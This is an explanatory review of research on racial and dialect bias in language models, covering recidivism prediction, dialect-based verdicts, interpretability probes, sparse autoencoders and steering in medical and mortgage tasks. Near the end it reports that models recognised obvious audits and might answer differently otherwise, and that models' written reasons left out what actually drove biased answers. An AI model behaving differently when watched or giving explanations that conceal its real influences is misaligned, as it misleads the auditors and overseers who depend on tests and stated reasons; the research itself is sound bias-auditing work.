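General-purpose language models can predict rearrest without training for the task. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) tried this with early models on the COMPAS data. The largest model's false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.5 times the rate for white defendants when the prompt left out race, and 2.21 times when the prompt included it. In ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.9. The 1.5 ratio doesn't show that the model inferred race, because differences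 in criminal records can produce such a gap on their own.

Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions covered age, sex, charge and criminal record, and the researchers ran every test with and without race. On average, the models were less than two percentage points behind COMPAS in accuracy, and the best came close to it only when the prompt stated race.

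All three models predicted new crimes more often than defendants were actually rearrested. The gap was largest for Hispanic defendants and smallest for Black defendants. Black defendants still received the most predictions of a new crime, almost 50% more than white or Hispanic defendants, partly because more of them were rearrested.

The models' predictions matched those of people recruited online 83% to 87% of the time, but matched COMPAS only 60% to 67% of the time. This difference may be weak evidence about how the models work, because the people read the same short descriptions as the models, while COMPAS used the answers to a long questionnaire.

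Mallari and colleagues also added an instruction to ignore protected characteristics and treat discrimination as illegal. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly improved or stayed the same, but Llama's fell because it predicted far fewer new crimes. The instruction also led to more refusals, especially about Black and Hispanic defendants.

Predictions changed even when the photo was a blank placeholder. The researchers attribute this to the presence of an image, but in the photo tests they had also told the models to act as a judge, which could have changed the answers too.

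Newer studies give little reason to prefer a language model for predicting recidivism. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), a model's predictions added nothing to what the existing data on defendants explained. Those data also predicted recidivism poorly, so this was a hard case. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) suggests instead using a language model to turn text into behavioural measures, which might help where standard records predict poorly. If the people being assessed wrote the text, their dialect could affect the measures.

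### Verdicts based on dialect

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dialect alone changes a model's answers. The prompts used tweets in African American English and in Standard American English, and never mentioned race. Some of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

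In one experiment, the researchers told eight models, up to GPT-4, that the author of a tweet was on trial for an unspecified crime. The tweet was the only evidence. They counted a conviction if

P(convicted given the tweet) > P(acquitted given the tweet)

In another, with 12 models, the author had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between life and death.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
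|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death | 27.7% | 22.8% |

These percentages measure an association and don't predict real verdicts, since no court would convict someone based on an unrelated tweet. The figures also combine the matched pairs with tweets on different subjects, so part of the difference could come from what people wrote about.

When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its top five adjectives were all positive, including "brilliant" and "ambitious". Its top five for speakers of African American English were all negative, including "suspicious" and "aggressive". Training with human feedback seemed to change only the direct answers. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives in those answers was −0.22 for GPT-3, which had no such training, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which did. For speakers of the dialect,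 the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that was not statistically significant.

No one seems to have repeated the trial experiments on newer models, but the underlying bias persists. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He asked yes-or-no questions about short texts, changing either the name or the dialect. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points:

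| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American instead of Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Would you hire this person? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

An audit that changed only names would have missed most of this. Törnberg suggests that developers have concentrated on the bias that is easiest to spot. He also tested whether models linked the texts to prison. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme model, linked none of the Standard English texts to prison, but 22% of the same texts in African American English.

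These gaps may be larger than they would be for ordinary writing. Törnberg produced the dialect texts by applying a list of grammatical features, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that more such features in a text lead to stronger stereotypes. He also showed the models both dialects in the same list, which may have widened the gaps further. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that three models rated African American English more negatively when the two versions of a tweet appeared together. They then trained a model to give both versions the same ratings. This reduced the gap on several traits when the tweets appeared separately, but not consistently when they appeared together.

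### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Dialect experiments show that a cue changes the answer, but not what happens in between. To study that, researchers examine the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict something, such as a patient's race, from them:

P(Black) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Here z is the list of numbers, or activations, taken from the model, and training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe predicts race well on new texts, the activations contain information about race, but the model may not use it.

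Single activations are usually hard to interpret, because each one responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations h as a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then reconstructs them:

z = f(Vh + c)

h ≈ Wz + b

Training the autoencoder determines V, W, c and b, and f sets weak values to zero. Each entry in z is a latent. Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so its label is an interpretation. One latent's public label was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it activated on heart valve replacements.

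Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the answer. To strengthen latent r, a researcher can add a multiple α of the largest value in the list, and then convert the list back into activations:

z′ᵣ = zᵣ + α × max(z)

Steering also works without an autoencoder. The researcher averages the activations for two groups of texts and adds a multiple of the difference:

h′ = h + α × (average for group 1 − average for group 2)

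A large enough α can push the model into a state that no real text would produce, so the size of the push matters when interpreting the result.

### A latent that tracked Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used all three methods on the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They took hospital discharge notes for adults who had reported their race as Black or white. For each note, they recorded the highest value each of about 16,000 latents reached on any token. They then trained a probe to predict race from these values.

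In both models, the latent with the most weight in the probe responded to mentions of African American identity. On its own, it predicted a patient's race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race, which suggests that the latent also responded to other cues.

The AUC alone doesn't prove this. If one patient in six was Black and every note that stated race was about a Black patient, a latent that responded only to those statements would reach 0.63. If half the patients were Black, it could reach only 0.54.

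The passages that activated the latent are better evidence. They included conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension, but also incarceration, gunshot wounds, an altercation with the police and cocaine use. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

They then strengthened the latent while the Gemma models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. The prompt asked for the patient's race, whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and the reasons. The table shows the change in the share of "yes" answers about belligerence:

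| Model | Black latent strengthened | White latent strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | +0.51 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | +0.80 | +0.09 |

Ahsan and Wallace conclude that making a patient "more Black" raises the predicted risk. The effect is large, but race may not explain all of it. The latent also responded to violence and prison, so strengthening it could have directly made the model treat the patient as violent, regardless of race. They also chose α to produce a high share of "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent, which favours large effects.

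The comparison with the white latent is also imperfect. In the middle layers, where the researchers found the Black latent, the candidates for a white latent also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers had to use latents from later layers instead.

### Removing the latent

If a latent carries racial bias, setting it to zero might remove the bias. Ahsan and Wallace first tried this on a simple task, in which the models invented a patient with a given condition. They compared it with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. These are the shares of invented patients who were Black:

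| Condition | No change | Instruction | Latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction every time. The researchers then tried more realistic tasks. The models read a summary of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions, or read a case and decided whether to offer pain medication. Each case came in a Black and a white version, and the measure was

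gap = log odds of "yes" for the Black version − log odds of "yes" for the white version

Every task showed a statistically significant gap. The largest was 0.51, for uterine fibroids, meaning the odds of "yes" were about 67% higher for the Black version. For pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

This time the researchers removed every latent they judged to be about race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and didn't change in the other three tests. Removing race latents from five layers at once worked no better. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the cocaine abuse test.

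Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks, information about race is spread across many latents and mixed with medical information. Removing more latents could therefore also remove facts the model needs. A model that read criminal records might have the same problem, because prior arrests both predict rearrest and vary with race.

### Equal mortgage decisions, unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, started with a model that showed no bias in its answers. They gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters). The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, one typically Black and one typically white. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. It made different decisions within only 22 pairs, and these split almost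 evenly between favoring the Black name and favoring the white name (p = 0.83).

The activations still differed. At each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann averaged the difference between the two applications at the last token, where the model gives its answer. The difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They describe this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it. But activations generally grow from layer to layer, and the difference was only about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, near its peak.

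The researchers then added multiples of this difference to the activations. They took the 32 approved applications with white names from a sample of 100 pairs and pushed their activations towards the average for Black names. In layers 18 to 24, the strongest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushing from Black names towards white ones had much less effect. In Qwen2.5, another model with equal approval rates, steering mostly changed decisions about applicants with Black names instead. Steering a third model, Llama 3.1, made its answers incoherent.

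These results show that information about names can affect the decision when amplified, but not that it affects ordinary decisions. The strongest amplification was 40 times the average difference, or roughly 40% of the size of the activations.

As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences within these pairs changed far fewer decisions, but they were also smaller, so they pushed the model less. A push of the same size in a random direction would be a stricter comparison.

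They also inserted the difference from later layers into layer 24, where it reversed decisions at lower values of α. They take this as evidence that the later layers still hold information relevant to the decision. But the difference is much larger in the later layers, so the same α produces a larger change.

Equal answers in a test don't guarantee equal treatment in practice either. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and might answer differently if they didn't.

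### Why only one study found a race latent

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four layers of Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders. Some latents responded differently to Black and white names, but none had a meaning related to race. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the information may be spread over many latents, or that an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents is too small to isolate it. Ahsan and Wallace found a race-related latent using autoencoders of the same size, so size alone probably doesn't explain the result, though the two studies used different models.

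Their texts also differed greatly:

| | Ahsan and Wallace | Tripathy and Buckmann |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Real hospital notes | Short invented applications |
| Sign of race | Anything in the note, including stated race | A name |
| Other differences between the groups | Many, including medical and social history | None |
| Part of the text examined | Strongest response anywhere | Mainly the last token |

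A latent for African American identity has more to respond to in a hospital note than in a mortgage application. The latent could also respond to a name but be inactive by the last token. Because the patients differed in more than race, a latent could help a probe predict race partly by responding to other things that are more common in Black patients' notes. Tripathy and Buckmann's matched pairs rule that out, but they contain so little text that they may not trigger associations that a longer document would.

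Two other studies suggest that race can be easier to find as a pattern across many activations than as a single latent. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied invented university and job applications. They searched a small Gemma model for a set of dimensions whose values, when copied from one applicant to another, would change the decision as if the name had changed. Copying the values had this effect in 74% to 85% of tests.

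Giving every applicant the average values in those dimensions reduced the model's racial bias by 37% to 57%. But the best set included 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so race was not confined to one place. Changing the prompt's format could also make the correction fail.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had more success with job applications. They found a direction for race by comparing the model's average activations for Black and white people in invented scenarios, and set every applicant's activation along that direction to the midpoint. If Black people averaged 6 and white people averaged 2, every applicant would be set to 4. On real CVs, this reduced racial and gender gaps in interview rates from as much as 12 percentage points to less than 2.5. The racial gaps had favoured Black applicants.

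The correction also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni group, so it didn't depend on names. It may have worked better than removing latents because it doesn't require an autoencoder to isolate race first.

### Reasons that leave out race

A judge who can't inspect activations might ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation may leave out what influenced it. In Ahsan and Wallace's steering test, the prompt made the models begin by stating the patient's race, and after steering, most answers called the patient Black. None of the reasons that followed mentioned race, and one answer cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. Leaving out race might be partly accurate if the latent acted through ideas about violence, but the reasons still didn't reveal what had changed the answer.

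Karvonen and Marks found the same problem without steering. Even when their models' decisions differed by race, the written reasoning gave neutral justifications.

A model's mention of race doesn't prove that race affected its prediction. In Mallari and colleagues' recidivism test, GPT-4o wrote that a 21-year-old defendant's race "may also be a factor to consider" because of disparities in the justice system. It then predicted that he would not reoffend. The researchers couldn't tell whether race had affected the prediction.

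### No direct evidence from criminal justice

Ahsan and Wallace's evidence comes from medicine, and Tripathy and Buckmann's comes from lending. Both pairs used general-purpose models rather than models trained specifically on criminal records. Tripathy and Buckmann say that criminal sentencing would need its own tests. No published study seems to have traced race inside a language model as it assesses defendants.

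The closest study is probably *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which examines how labelling someone a criminal changes a model's choices. One of its methods is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether they change the answer. The study doesn't test race or use criminal records.

Other work in criminal justice compares only the models' answers. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied the details of Chinese court cases, including whether a defendant was Han or from an ethnic minority. For one model, LFM 7B, the effect of ethnicity was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.077), but the effect of being a foreigner was (p = 0.007).

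A model trained on police reports might represent race more clearly than Gemma does, because officers often record it. Its representation of race might also be harder to separate from those of arrests and neighbourhoods. If researchers found a latent that responded to mentions of both Black suspects and prior arrests, they couldn't tell from the latent whether the two go together because of offending, policing or the way officers write.
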